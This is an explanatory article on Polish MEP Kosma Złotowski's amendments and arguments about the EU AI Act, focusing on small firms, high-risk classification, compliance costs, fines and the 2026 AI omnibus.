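# Kosma Złotowski on competitiveness, small firms and regulatory burden in EU rules on AI

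## Who is Kosma Złotowski, and what does he argue about AI rules?

Kosma Złotowski, born in Bydgoszcz in 1964, is a Polish Member of the European Parliament. He belongs to Law and Justice, a national-conservative party, and sits in the European Conservatives and Reformists group (ECR). He was previously mayor of Bydgoszcz and served in both chambers of the Polish parliament. In July 2024 MEPs elected him as one of Parliament's five Quaestors, who handle administrative and financial matters that concern the members themselves. He won the last seat on a second ballot with 335 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament’s new Bureau elected*. The term lasts two and a half years, the Brussels news service Agence Europe reported, so his runs to January 2027. His official profile, the European Parliament's *Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI*, still showed him in the post in November 2026. It also listed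 him as a full member of the transport committee (TRAN) and a substitute on four others, including the committees on the internal market (IMCO) and legal affairs (JURI).

Złotowski has pressed for lighter AI rules since 2020, mainly for the sake of small firms. He did not draft Parliament's text of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, but in 2023 he publicly welcomed having such a law. How much lighter his rules would be, and who would lose out, depends on how the Act works.

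### How the AI Act works

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI mostly by what people use it for. *Czy regulacja sprawi, że UE stanie się najbardziej zaufaną potęgą w dziedzinie* (Euronews, 2025) gives the usual summary of four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the next level down, only if those systems meet a long list of requirements. The main duty at the level below that is disclosure. People must know that they are talking to a chatbot, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces almost no new duties.

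The approved text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), also has separate rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on these models. Parliament's negotiators wrote one after ChatGPT appeared.

Most of the dispute over cost concerns the high-risk level, which an AI system can reach in two ways. Under the first, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by existing EU safety rules, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and those rules require an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that halts an industrial press when a hand comes too close could qualify. The second is through Annex III, a list of uses that includes recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and parts of police and border work. A tool that ranks CVs is on the list because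 employers use it to decide whom to interview. The final law does not treat an Annex III system as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

If a twenty-person firm in Poznań builds a CV-ranking tool that counts as high-risk, the firm is the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market. It must run a risk-management process for as long as the tool is in use. It must also make sure that its training data are relevant and representative, and check them for bias. It has to write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, supply instructions, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and test its accuracy and its resistance to errors and attacks. It also needs a quality-management system. It must then complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against all these requirements. For most Annex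 III uses the provider may do this itself, while a medical device typically goes to an outside certifier. Afterwards the firm registers the tool in an EU database, monitors its performance and reports serious incidents. The employer who buys the tool, the deployer, has fewer duties, chiefly to follow the instructions and have a competent person oversee it.

The argument about small firms starts from the fact that much of that work costs about the same whether the Poznań firm has ten customers or ten thousand.

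One form of relief in the Act is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. In the Commission's draft, testing followed an agreed plan under the authorities' direct supervision and was meant to bring the system into compliance. Agence Europe was therefore a little generous in May 2023 when it described sandboxes as a chance to test for a set period "without necessarily having to comply with the regulatory framework". Under the adopted law, a firm that follows the plan in good faith is exempt from administrative fines but remains liable for damage to other people.

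The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In March 2026, Parliament voted by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a position that would delay them, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The delay was part of a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus. Parliament adopted the package on 16 June 2026, according to *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, a commentary from the Polish Institute of International Affairs.

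### How an amendment becomes law, or fails

Parliament gives each proposal to a lead committee, and other committees may send it their opinions. On the AI Act, IMCO shared the lead with the civil liberties committee (LIBE), while TRAN and JURI were among those giving opinions. An amendment that Złotowski tabled in TRAN could therefore change only TRAN's opinion, which the lead committees were generally free to ignore.

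Members of the lead committees debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June 2022, by Agence Europe's count. A committee can hardly work through so many one by one, so the rapporteurs, who draft the committee's text, meet the shadow rapporteurs, who follow the file for the other political groups, and merge the amendments into compromises. Most of the original wording is dropped at that stage. The AI Act compromise passed in committee on 11 May 2023 and in the full Parliament on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to Citeline's *EU AI Act Proposal Adopted By Parliament In Landslide Plenary Vote*. Talks with the Council, where the national governments sit, began that evening. Parliament approved the result in a final vote on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, according to Agence Europe (2024).

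On the day of the committee vote, the ECR Group's *EU regulation addresses concerns of AI critics* listed sandboxes and help for smaller firms among the "ECR proposals" in the compromise. Political groups tend to give themselves generous credit, but this claim has some basis, because Złotowski had argued for sandboxes in January 2021, three months before the Commission published its draft. However, the draft already contained an article on sandboxes, which his own amendments sought to revise, and speakers from other groups praised sandboxes just as warmly. He wanted sandboxes early and helped negotiate the text that kept them, but so many people worked on that text that it is hard to give him more credit than that.

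### His work on AI files

Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, lists his proposed changes to the Act in *272 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2021/0106(COD)*. He tabled them in JURI in March 2022, in TRAN in May and before the joint IMCO and LIBE committees in June. The total overstates how many separate ideas he had, because many of the amendments repeat text tabled in another committee and some also carry the names of colleagues such as Adam Bielan, another Polish member of the ECR. Repeating a text was useful because it put the text before the members who would write Parliament's position. Broadly, the amendments would have classified fewer systems as high-risk and loosened several of the provider's duties.

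He also took part in the negotiations. ECR Group's *Parliament position on AI Act a great starting point for negotiations* lists him as the group's shadow rapporteur in IMCO and the Dutch member Rob Rooken as its shadow rapporteur in LIBE. Parltrack's *31 Shadow opinions of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI* also lists him as shadow rapporteur for two committee opinions on the Act.

Złotowski's largest AI role in the current term has been on liability. He became rapporteur for IMCO's opinion on the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to make it easier to sue for harm caused by AI where someone was at fault, and signed the standard conflict-of-interest declaration for that post on 24 September 2024. He later opposed the proposal outright. He was also ECR shadow rapporteur on the directive in JURI, according to *Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI* (2026) on MP of the Week, an independent site built on Parliament's data. He has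 since been shadow rapporteur on generative AI and copyright, on the Council of Europe's AI convention, and for an opinion on the AI omnibus.

The same site lists his declared meetings with outside interests. As rapporteur on AI liability he held six, with Cisco, Qualcomm, the software lobby BSA, a business association named the AI Chamber, the record industry's international federation, and the European Consumer Organisation. He met Apple and OpenAI separately about AI policy. The list also includes Polish employers' groups, some of whose members are small firms. The individual companies he met about AI are large, though his argument rests on small ones. The list does not show who persuaded him.

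### The argument in his own words

The earliest version dates from 15 December 2020, when JURI was preparing an opinion on digital policy and AI. In a new paragraph, recorded in Parltrack's *30 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2020/2216(INI)*, he wrote that many smaller firms do not realise how much their own data are worth, have no means of processing them and are poorly prepared for a digital economy. In a second new paragraph, he argued that weak competition in AI services already created barriers for smaller firms, so future legislation should consider how much administrative and financial burden different companies can bear.

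Six weeks later, on 26 January 2021, he tabled a more general paragraph in IMCO, warning against over-regulating AI and defining the risk categories too widely. It asked the Commission to put investment first and to regulate only where necessary to reduce social harm, give legal certainty or keep the rules the same across the EU. These exceptions are broad enough that a supporter of the AI Act could argue the whole Act falls within them, and much of his later disagreement over the Act is about how broadly to read them.

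In some amendments from the same batch, Złotowski asked for more rules. He wanted private companies to hand over certain data free of charge if they had collected it while providing publicly funded services such as transport. He also called for full transparency about the algorithms that platforms use to set prices and profile users, especially platforms registered outside the EU. He described the lack of clear European rules on who is responsible when AI malfunctions as "one of the key barriers" to its wide use, a view in tension with his later campaign against the AI Liability Directive.

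His 2020 amendments on AI in transport are similarly mixed. In Parltrack's *11 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2020/2012(INL)*, he predicts that self-driving cars will cost too much for many people to own, so a public scheme will have to provide access. He asks the Commission to consider the effect on transport workers' jobs when it drafts AI laws, and wants proper funding for infrastructure so that poorer regions do not miss out. Although he welcomed common standards, he struck out a paragraph that would have had the Commission explore giving an existing EU agency the power to enforce AI rules in transport and impose sanctions.

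By June 2023 the text was nearly finished, and Złotowski sounded content with it when he spoke for the ECR group. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) includes his speech of 13 June, in Polish. He compared AI to a medicine with side effects and said it could bring far more benefit than trouble. He said the ECR had cared most about balancing new administrative duties, above all for smaller European technology firms, with proper protection for consumers and citizens. He thanked the rapporteurs for finding that compromise and asked for the rules as soon as possible.

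Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, spoke more forcefully about competitiveness that day than Złotowski did. Voss complained of proposals driven by fear, asked how Europe could catch up with the world's best that way, and demanded more exemptions for small firms and start-ups. From the other side, Kateřina Konečná of The Left objected that the text no longer automatically treated AI in hiring and dismissal as high-risk. Members across the chamber shared the concern for small firms, and Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two rapporteurs, also spoke up for them. Złotowski's distinctive positions appear far more in his amendments than in what he said from the floor.

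After the vote on 14 June he called the text a good starting point for further amendments, particularly on innovation. A month earlier he had given an economic reason for optimism about AI, saying that if Europeans seriously want a shorter working week, they will have to be more productive, and that AI tools could make them so. Since then he has spoken in debates on the burden of EU rules, including one in October 2024 on cutting bureaucracy, which appears in Parltrack's *8 Plenary speeches of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI*, and one in October 2026 on reporting obligations.

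### Is Europe behind, and is regulation the reason?

No dated statement has come to light in which Złotowski warns, as critics of the AI Act often do, that it will leave Europe behind the United States and China. The warning does not appear in his June 2023 speech or in his press statements on the two votes that spring. In January 2021 he edited a similar comparison out of a draft, changing a paragraph on venture capital so that it compared the EU with "other markets" instead of "its two biggest competitors". His group, the ECR, does make the argument. After a committee vote on the AI omnibus in March 2026, his ECR colleague Assita Kanko said that with overly complex or burdensome rules "Europe risks falling behind", according to the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*.

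In that venture-capital amendment, Złotowski argued that European start-ups could not raise enough money at home, so they grew abroad and the benefits went with them. He proposed broadening the sources of capital, including by encouraging successful business people to invest in young companies.

The figures support him on the size of the gap. Between 2013 and 2023, American firms attracted about $486 billion in private capital, more than six times the roughly $76 billion that EU firms attracted, according to a PISM policy paper on advanced AI. The paper describes investment as the main influence on how the technology develops. The investment gap also leads to a gap in computing power, because the data centres that train large models cost billions.

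The AI Act cannot have opened the gap, because that decade ended before the Act came into force, and for most of it the Act had not been proposed. Older EU laws, such as those on data protection, may have put off some investors, and fear of the coming Act may have done so towards the end of the decade.

The case against regulation still has official backing. In June 2026, PISM described the Commission's response to two reports it had ordered on Europe's economy, one by Mario Draghi and one by Enrico Letta, both former Italian prime ministers. The Commission concluded that companies pay too much to comply with EU rules and that excessive regulation harms competitiveness. That conclusion covers EU law in general, including climate reporting, and does not quantify how much AI rules contribute. In its commentary on the AI omnibus, however, PISM warns that loosening the AI Act may itself hurt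 European companies.

The causes also overlap. An investor may avoid a European start-up because selling in 27 countries means dealing with 27 sets of national rules, which appears in the statistics as a shortage of capital. A single EU law can ease this problem, which is why Złotowski counted uniform rules among the good reasons to regulate. The shortage of capital is the best-documented part of Europe's lag, and a lighter AI Act would ease it only indirectly, by making European firms somewhat cheaper to run and so somewhat more attractive to fund.

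## Which systems did he want the AI Act to cover?

A company whose software falls outside the high-risk category avoids nearly all the work a provider must otherwise do. Złotowski's amendments on scope could therefore have saved firms more work than any cut to individual duties. They changed what counts as AI, which uses count as high-risk, and who is responsible for general-purpose AI. Some would also have made the Act stricter.

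### What counts as AI

The Commission's 2021 definition counted software as AI if its developers had used a method listed in Annex I and it could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people had set. The list was broad. It included machine learning, expert systems, which apply rules that specialists write by hand, and "statistical approaches", which, read literally, could include a regression in a spreadsheet.

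Złotowski kept a list of techniques and added a test of behaviour. In his JURI version, the software had to "display intelligent behaviour", act "with some degree of autonomy", and infer how to reach its objectives by learning, reasoning or modelling (European Parliament, 2022). The first phrase comes almost word for word from the Commission's 2018 AI strategy. A regulator would have struggled to test for intelligent behaviour, so the requirement to infer would probably have decided most cases. In June, in his version for IMCO and LIBE, he tightened that requirement so that the system had to use "data-driven models created through learning or reasoning" (Parltrack).

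In JURI and TRAN he widened the list slightly by adding "forecasting" to the statistical methods. In June he appears to have narrowed it, replacing the entry for expert systems and other logic-based methods with "other data-driven approaches" and including statistical methods only where they extract decisions from data automatically. A benefits calculator that applies rules written by its programmers could have counted as AI under the Commission's draft, but almost certainly would not under his June text.

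The rapporteurs' text, by contrast, relied on the broadest possible definition of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. In the recital that explains the definition, Benifei and Tudorache's *Draft Report* (2022) no longer described the objectives as "human-defined", a term Złotowski kept.

The adopted Article 3(1) has no list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after release, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives. A recital adds that the definition should not cover software that only executes rules written by people. Inference and autonomy, which Złotowski had asked for, are central to the law. However, they match the OECD's definition, and he was one of many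 who wanted them. The rapporteurs prevailed on objectives. The law still covers logic-based systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, which his June wording would probably have left out.

### Which uses count as high-risk

Under the Commission's draft, every system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk, however trivial its role. Złotowski wanted such systems to count as high-risk only "if they pose a risk of harm" to physical health and safety or to human rights. Taken alone, this would have changed little, because it set no minimum level of risk and a tool that helps allocate jobs, loans or school places nearly always poses some risk to rights. The adopted law sets the threshold at a *significant* risk, so on this point it is easier on companies than his amendment.

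A second, much broader amendment would have removed the high-risk label from any system whose output is a recommendation that a person must turn into a decision, and from any system that does not lead to autonomous decisions or actions. It applied whether a system was classed as high-risk through the rules on products or through Annex III. Software that marks possible tumours for a radiologist would not have counted as high-risk, although medical device law would still have applied to it.

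Taken literally, the exemption would have applied to all or most of the systems in parts of Annex III. The Commission's list included systems "intended to assist" authorities in examining asylum applications, and a system that assists an official inherently makes recommendations. Most credit scores are also recommendations, because a loan officer can overrule them.

He also rewrote several entries in the list itself.

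| Use | Commission, 2021 | Złotowski, 2022 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply | Only if failure would directly cause significant harm; his TRAN version added air and rail traffic | Road traffic, the same utilities and critical digital infrastructure; the entry has no such condition |
| Credit scoring | High-risk, unless a small provider puts the system into service for its own use | Keeps that exception and adds one for low-value credit to buy movable goods | High-risk, except for detecting financial fraud |
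| Fraud detection | No general exception | A recital calling it neither high-risk nor prohibited | An exception within the credit-scoring entry |
| Insurance | Absent | Premiums, underwriting and claims, except low-value property insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |

Fraud detection is his clearest success here, though the final exception is narrower than his. The adopted exception is part of the list of high-risk systems and is binding, whereas a recital only guides how courts read a law. On credit scoring, he had kept the Commission's exception for small providers and wanted another for small loans, such as one for a washing machine, but the final law has neither. A small lender that builds its own scoring tool is therefore worse off than under the original draft.

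For products, he asked in JURI that only the "main" safety component of a product should count. To avoid duplication, he also wanted the Commission to look for gaps in existing car-safety law before adding AI rules to it. Neither idea shaped the 2024 text much, but the 2026 omnibus moved partly towards the second. It takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct application, according to Mondaq's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, so software that halts an industrial press will fall mainly under the machinery rules. The omnibus also rewords "safety component", but in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the term still covers a part whose failure endangers people or property, whether or not it is the main one.

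### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the employer uses the Poznań firm's CV-ranking tool. The tool scores all 400 CVs, and a recruiter reads the top twenty and decides whom to interview.

The Commission's draft classes the tool as high-risk, whatever part the recruiter plays in the decision, because Annex III lists "screening or filtering applications". Two liberal members of JURI, Karen Melchior and Yana Toom, thought this too weak and proposed banning such tools. They argued that several American companies had already abandoned recruitment systems that discriminated, notably against women.

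Złotowski's text leads to the opposite result. The tool meets his definition of AI because it learned from data, and it poses a risk to human rights because it could discriminate. But it only produces a ranking, and a recruiter makes the decision, so the recommendation exemption frees it from the high-risk duties. His TRAN version covered only systems whose "sole purpose" is recruitment, so a personnel package that also handled holiday requests might have avoided those duties on that ground too.

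The exemption also weakened one of his own proposals. In June 2022 he tabled a right to an explanation for anyone seriously affected by a decision made "by or with the assistance of" a high-risk system. If both amendments had passed, few assisted decisions would have qualified, because most systems that only assist would no longer have been high-risk. Another of his amendments would have required users of any AI system that assesses people to tell those people about it. The applicant in 380th place would have learned that software had assessed her, but the Act would have given her no right to know why she ranked so low.

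Under the adopted law the tool is high-risk again. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also fit one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
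- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The ranking tool is high-risk even if the firm argues that ranking is preparatory work, because scoring applicants on their education and career is profiling, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. A tool that only converted CVs into a common format would probably be exempt, though its provider would have to document why. The omnibus delay gives the ranking tool's provider more time. Parliament's committees backed December 2027 as the new date for the Annex III duties, according to European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts its position on AI Omnibus*.

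### Is a recommendation less dangerous than a decision?

Złotowski gave no written reasons for the exemption in JURI, so the following case for it is a reconstruction. The harm to a job applicant comes from the employer's decision, and the employer already answers for that decision under discrimination law. A recruiter can also notice things that a ranking leaves out, such as a good reason for a career break. And exempting companies from the high-risk duties if they keep a person in charge will lead more of them to do so. The Council accepted a weaker form of this reasoning in December 2022, when it proposed to exempt systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision.

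The objection to Złotowski's exemption is that people tend to follow a machine's recommendations. The Commission's draft already called this tendency "automation bias" and required providers to help human overseers stay aware of it, particularly with systems that give recommendations. The exemption would have exempted many of the systems this safeguard was mainly meant for.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested the tendency in a hiring task in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, some of them with advice from a simulated AI that favoured applicants of a particular race. Participants who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, selected the racial groups at equal rates. Those with a biased AI favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. The participants were taking part in an online experiment, and a recruiter who has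 to work with the person hired may well take more care. Still, an effect that large makes it hard to rely on a person to filter out an AI's bias.

In the Poznań example, the recruiter never opens 380 of the applications, so for those applicants the ranking is the decision, however the provider's instructions describe it. Under Złotowski's wording, the exemption depended on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act takes from the provider's own documents and sales material. A provider could therefore have made much of its case for exemption by writing that a person always decides. The adopted test is whether the system materially influences the outcome. It is harder to apply, and small firms will have to pay for some legal advice, but it comes closer to what matters to the applicant.

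### General-purpose AI

The Commission's draft based its duties on a system's intended purpose and had no rules for AI that lacks one. Złotowski wanted to make that gap explicit with a new Article 52a, under which placing a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act. Anyone who then used the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider and take on the duties. This would apply whether or not the system was open source. A related amendment to the definitions stated that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose.

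The idea came from the Council. Simmons & Simmons' *EU AI Act* (2022) dates the Council's first proposed changes to November 2021. That text, from the Slovenian presidency, contained an Article 52a with essentially the same four paragraphs. He was bringing to Parliament's committees a position that governments were already discussing.

The article would have spared a European start-up that trains its own model, but most small firms build on somebody else's model, and they would have borne the whole burden of compliance. If the Poznań firm had built its tool on a large American model, it would have had to vouch for training data that it had never seen. Złotowski recognised this difficulty and proposed a recital under which suppliers of general-purpose systems "should cooperate, as appropriate" with such firms. But a recital creates no duty, and a twenty-person company has little leverage over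 a large supplier. In JURI, a group of Social Democrats led by Ibán García Del Blanco proposed a binding obligation on developers to pass on the information that others need to comply, which would have served small firms better than Złotowski's recital.

The adopted law is closer to their approach. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group. Part of Złotowski's approach survives, because a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes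 its provider.

He tabled his article some months before ChatGPT came out, when few legislators thought much about these models. The text he welcomed in June 2023 already contained duties for the models' developers.

### Research

The articles of the 2021 draft had no exemption for research. Złotowski proposed one for systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, and another for research activity that does not lead to a product on the market. Both are in the adopted law, the first in nearly his JURI wording. The second now excludes testing in real-world conditions, so it does not cover a firm that tries out an unfinished tool on real applicants. Like Article 52a, these provisions had backing well beyond the ECR. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, and two colleagues tabled almost the same sentence on research activity in JURI.

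### Where he asked for stricter rules, and where he loosened the bans

In several places Złotowski added harm to the "natural environment" to the grounds on which the Commission may extend Annex III. The adopted law limits those grounds to health, safety and fundamental rights. His drafting was inconsistent, because his risk-of-harm test for Annex III systems left out the environment. The Commission could have listed a use because it polluted rivers, but the systems themselves would then have been excluded if they posed no risk to people.

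Insurance was a more substantial addition. His entry covered premiums, underwriting and claims for almost every kind of policy, including car insurance, while the final law covers only life and health insurance. His version would have been more expensive for a small insurance start-up.

He also wanted to extend the ban on social scoring. The Commission had proposed to stop public authorities from scoring people's behaviour where this led to unjustified "detrimental or unfavourable treatment". Złotowski added "preferential" treatment, which would have stopped a city from using such scores to move well-behaved residents up the housing queue. His reasoning is sound, because moving some residents up the queue makes others wait longer. The adopted ban omits "preferential" but also covers private companies.

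He proposed loosening other rules. He wanted to add the word "intended" to the ban on subliminal manipulation, which would have made breaches harder to prove. The adopted ban also covers techniques that merely have a manipulative effect. He wanted to count remote biometric identification as high-risk only when people had not consented to it, and to exclude systems that just confirm a person's identity, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone. That exclusion is now law. In JURI, and again before IMCO and LIBE, he also proposed exempting foreign authorities from the Act when they use AI to cooperate with the EU on border checks and asylum. The final exemption covers only police and judicial cooperation and requires safeguards for people's rights.

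Złotowski's position on live facial recognition by police in public places is the hardest to describe as deregulation. The Commission proposed a ban with three exceptions: searches for victims, including missing children; imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks; and the pursuit of people suspected of serious crimes. Złotowski deleted the exception for suspects, as did Emmanuel Maurel of The Left. He also turned the reference to missing children into a separate exception for all missing people, especially minors and people with conditions that affect memory or communication. Police could have used the technology to find a pensioner with dementia, but could have used it to find a murder suspect only if the suspect posed an imminent threat. Lawmakers adopted the exception for missing people of any age and kept the one for suspects, limiting it to listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence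 of at least four years.

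## What did he propose to cut the cost of compliance, and how large is that cost?

Złotowski also tried to make the duties cheaper for systems that stayed high-risk. How much a small firm could have saved depends on the cost of those duties, and most of the commonly cited figures come from one study.

### What the duties cost

In 2021 Andrea Renda and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, estimated the cost of compliance in a study for the European Commission. They broke the requirements into tasks and priced the working hours for each. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, the total came to €29,277, or about 17%. Accuracy and robustness accounted for the largest share, €10,733, followed by human oversight at €7,764. Training data cost €2,763. These figures are for a company that does none of this work already. The Commission assumed that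 firms would do much of it anyway, and put a provider's cost at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

CEPS estimated that the quality-management system would cost a further €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. If the Poznań firm has a turnover of €5 million, setting one up would take between 4% and 7% of a year's revenue. For a company with a hundred times the turnover, it would take less than 0.1%.

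The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, used the study's numbers to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. Three of the CEPS researchers replied in September 2021 that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that met none of the requirements already. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, which would reduce the €31 billion to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion, before subtracting the cost of work that companies do anyway.

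That seems a good reason to discard the €31 billion figure. The €400,000 figure is more defensible, because it is roughly CEPS's own highest estimate for setting up a quality-management system plus a year's maintenance. Many firms already have such a system, but a start-up whose first product ranks job applicants may well not, and Złotowski's argument is about firms like that.

All these figures are forecasts based on the 2021 draft. Robert Kilian and colleagues interviewed companies about the final Act for *European AI Standards* (2025), published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Interviews cannot give an average cost, and companies that face a new law have a reason to sound worried. But they were right to worry that the technical standards would arrive too late for them to prepare properly. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late standards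 and slow preparations by national governments made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

The Commission had sounded more relaxed in January 2025. Piotr Müller (2024), another Polish member of the ECR, had asked in *AI Act implementation relief* what it would do about the burden on start-ups and whether it planned to help companies pay for compliance. Virkkunen (2025) replied in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* that the vast majority of AI systems escape the Act's main obligations and that many high-risk systems need only a self-assessment. She also pointed to sandboxes, training and more than 150 innovation hubs, which had delivered over 20,000 services to small firms, but she announced no new money for compliance costs. Her first point explains why the total cost is modest, but it does not help a firm whose only product is on the high-risk list. Self-assessment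 saves that firm a certifier's fee, but the firm must still do all the compliance work.

### Cheaper duties

Złotowski's simplest proposal for cutting costs was to avoid duplicate work. The Commission's draft let banks fold the AI Act's risk management into procedures they already had. He proposed the same for any AI system that already needed a risk assessment under other EU law, "without the need to conduct a separate, additional" one, as Parltrack records. The maker of a diagnostic tool, for example, already manages risk under medical device law. The adopted law allows this in similar terms. The omnibus goes further and lets the Commission limit specific duties under the AI Act where product law protects people equally well.

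His position on training data was also close to the final law. The draft required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which hardly any real data set is. He wanted data diverse enough to reduce bias, but required it to be representative, free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". The law, like the Council's text, applies that phrase to errors and completeness, but it still requires data to be "sufficiently representative". Relaxing the requirement saves little by CEPS's figures. The legal risk mattered more, because the draft set the same top band of fines for breaching the data rules as for banned practices.

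He went much further on human oversight, proposing in TRAN that the duty apply only where oversight had "a proven added value" for safety or rights, shown by higher measured accuracy. The proposal has some merit, since oversight is the second-largest item in the CEPS estimate and people in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues often went along with a biased system. But accuracy is a poor test. If a CV tool learned from past hiring decisions that disadvantaged older applicants, an overseer who corrects for this may lower its measured accuracy. Proving the value of oversight would also mean paying for trials with and without an overseer.

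The amendment is also hard to reconcile with his exemption for recommendations, which relied on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. The amendment presumed that the person adds nothing until someone proves otherwise. When he put the idea to the lead committees, he included it only in a recital. The adopted law requires human oversight of every high-risk system, in proportion to its risks.

Some amendments would have shifted costs from providers to their customers. After a sale, the provider would have been responsible for compliance only where it had "actual control" over the system, and a user who departed from the instructions would have borne "sole responsibility". That would have helped the Poznań firm at the expense of its customers, many of which are also small firms.

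### Trade secrets

A small developer may own little of value besides its code and data, so Złotowski tried to limit what it had to reveal. He wanted to keep trade secrets and source code out of the EU's database. He also proposed replacing regulators' "full" access to training data with "adequate" and, in his June version, "sufficient" access.

More questionably, he wanted providers to describe their methods and the logic of their algorithms in the technical documentation only if this disclosed no confidential information. That documentation goes to regulators and certifiers, who must keep it confidential. Since how a commercial algorithm works is nearly always confidential, a provider could have withheld what the regulator most needed to check. The adopted law has no such exception. It protects trade secrets by requiring regulators to keep them confidential, and it lets regulators demand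 source code only when tests and documents have not settled whether a system complies.

### Help for small firms

Two measures that look like Złotowski's were already in the Commission's draft. Under a recital he amended, certifiers should consider small providers' needs when setting fees, and governments should accept documents in a widely understood language. He added the passage on fraud detection. His amendment to another recital would have raised translation costs by having providers write their documentation "in the language of the Member State concerned". A Polish firm selling in five countries might have needed five versions.

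The Commission's draft let each government decide whether to set up a central contact point for companies. Złotowski proposed making the contact point compulsory and reachable electronically, and the final law requires both.

Złotowski proposed deleting Article 41 in both JURI and the lead committees, which would probably have hurt small firms. A company that follows the official European standards can presume that it meets the Act's requirements, which is much cheaper than interpreting them itself. Article 41 let the Commission write "common specifications" with the same legal effect where standards were missing or inadequate. He may have trusted industry's standard-setters more than Commission officials, or worried that companies would have to follow two sets of rules. Both concerns are reasonable, but the standards came late, and without Article 41 the Act would have had no fallback. The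 adopted law keeps the power but restricts when the Commission may use it.

### What a fine could cost

In JURI, Złotowski proposed halving the maximum fines in all three bands. The top band would fall from €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover to €15 million or 3%. He kept the words "whichever is higher".

Those words matter more to a small firm than the halving. In every band of both versions, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum only if turnover is above €500 million. A firm that qualifies as an SME by turnover can have at most about €50 million, so the fixed sum would nearly always have determined an SME's maximum fine. The adopted Article 99 reverses the rule for SMEs and applies whichever figure is lower. For a firm with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum fines compare as follows.

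| Breach | Commission, 2021 | Złotowski, JURI, 2022 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €30 million | €15 million | €350,000 |
| Poor training data in a high-risk system | €30 million | €15 million | €150,000 |
| Most other high-risk duties | €20 million | €10 million | €150,000 |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10 million | €5 million | €50,000 |

The maximum fine Złotowski proposed was three times a firm's annual turnover. Regulators would probably not have imposed it, since the draft already told governments to consider small providers' economic viability when setting penalties. But a lawyer advising a firm with €5 million in turnover on its worst case would have cited a fine of €15 million under his proposal, compared with €350,000 under the law.

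For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, his amendment would have cut the maximum fine for a banned practice from €6 billion to €3 billion. The adopted law raises it to €7 billion. His amendment would have benefited the largest companies most. He did not submit it again before the lead committees.

He did repeat another proposal there, that a company already fined under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, should face no further penalty under the AI Act. The aim is fair if both fines punish the same act, but he did not limit the proposal to such cases. Read literally, it would have protected a company fined €5,000 for a badly run mailing list from any later fine for a discriminatory hiring tool. Under the adopted law, regulators take an earlier fine for the same conduct into account when they set the amount of a new one.

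### Duties he added

Some of his amendments from June 2022 would have made compliance more expensive. For instance, his proposed duty to tell people that AI was assessing them also covered systems that recommend "information, goods or services" to them. A small online shop with a "you may also like" panel would have had to publish a notice about it. The adopted duty covers only high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people.

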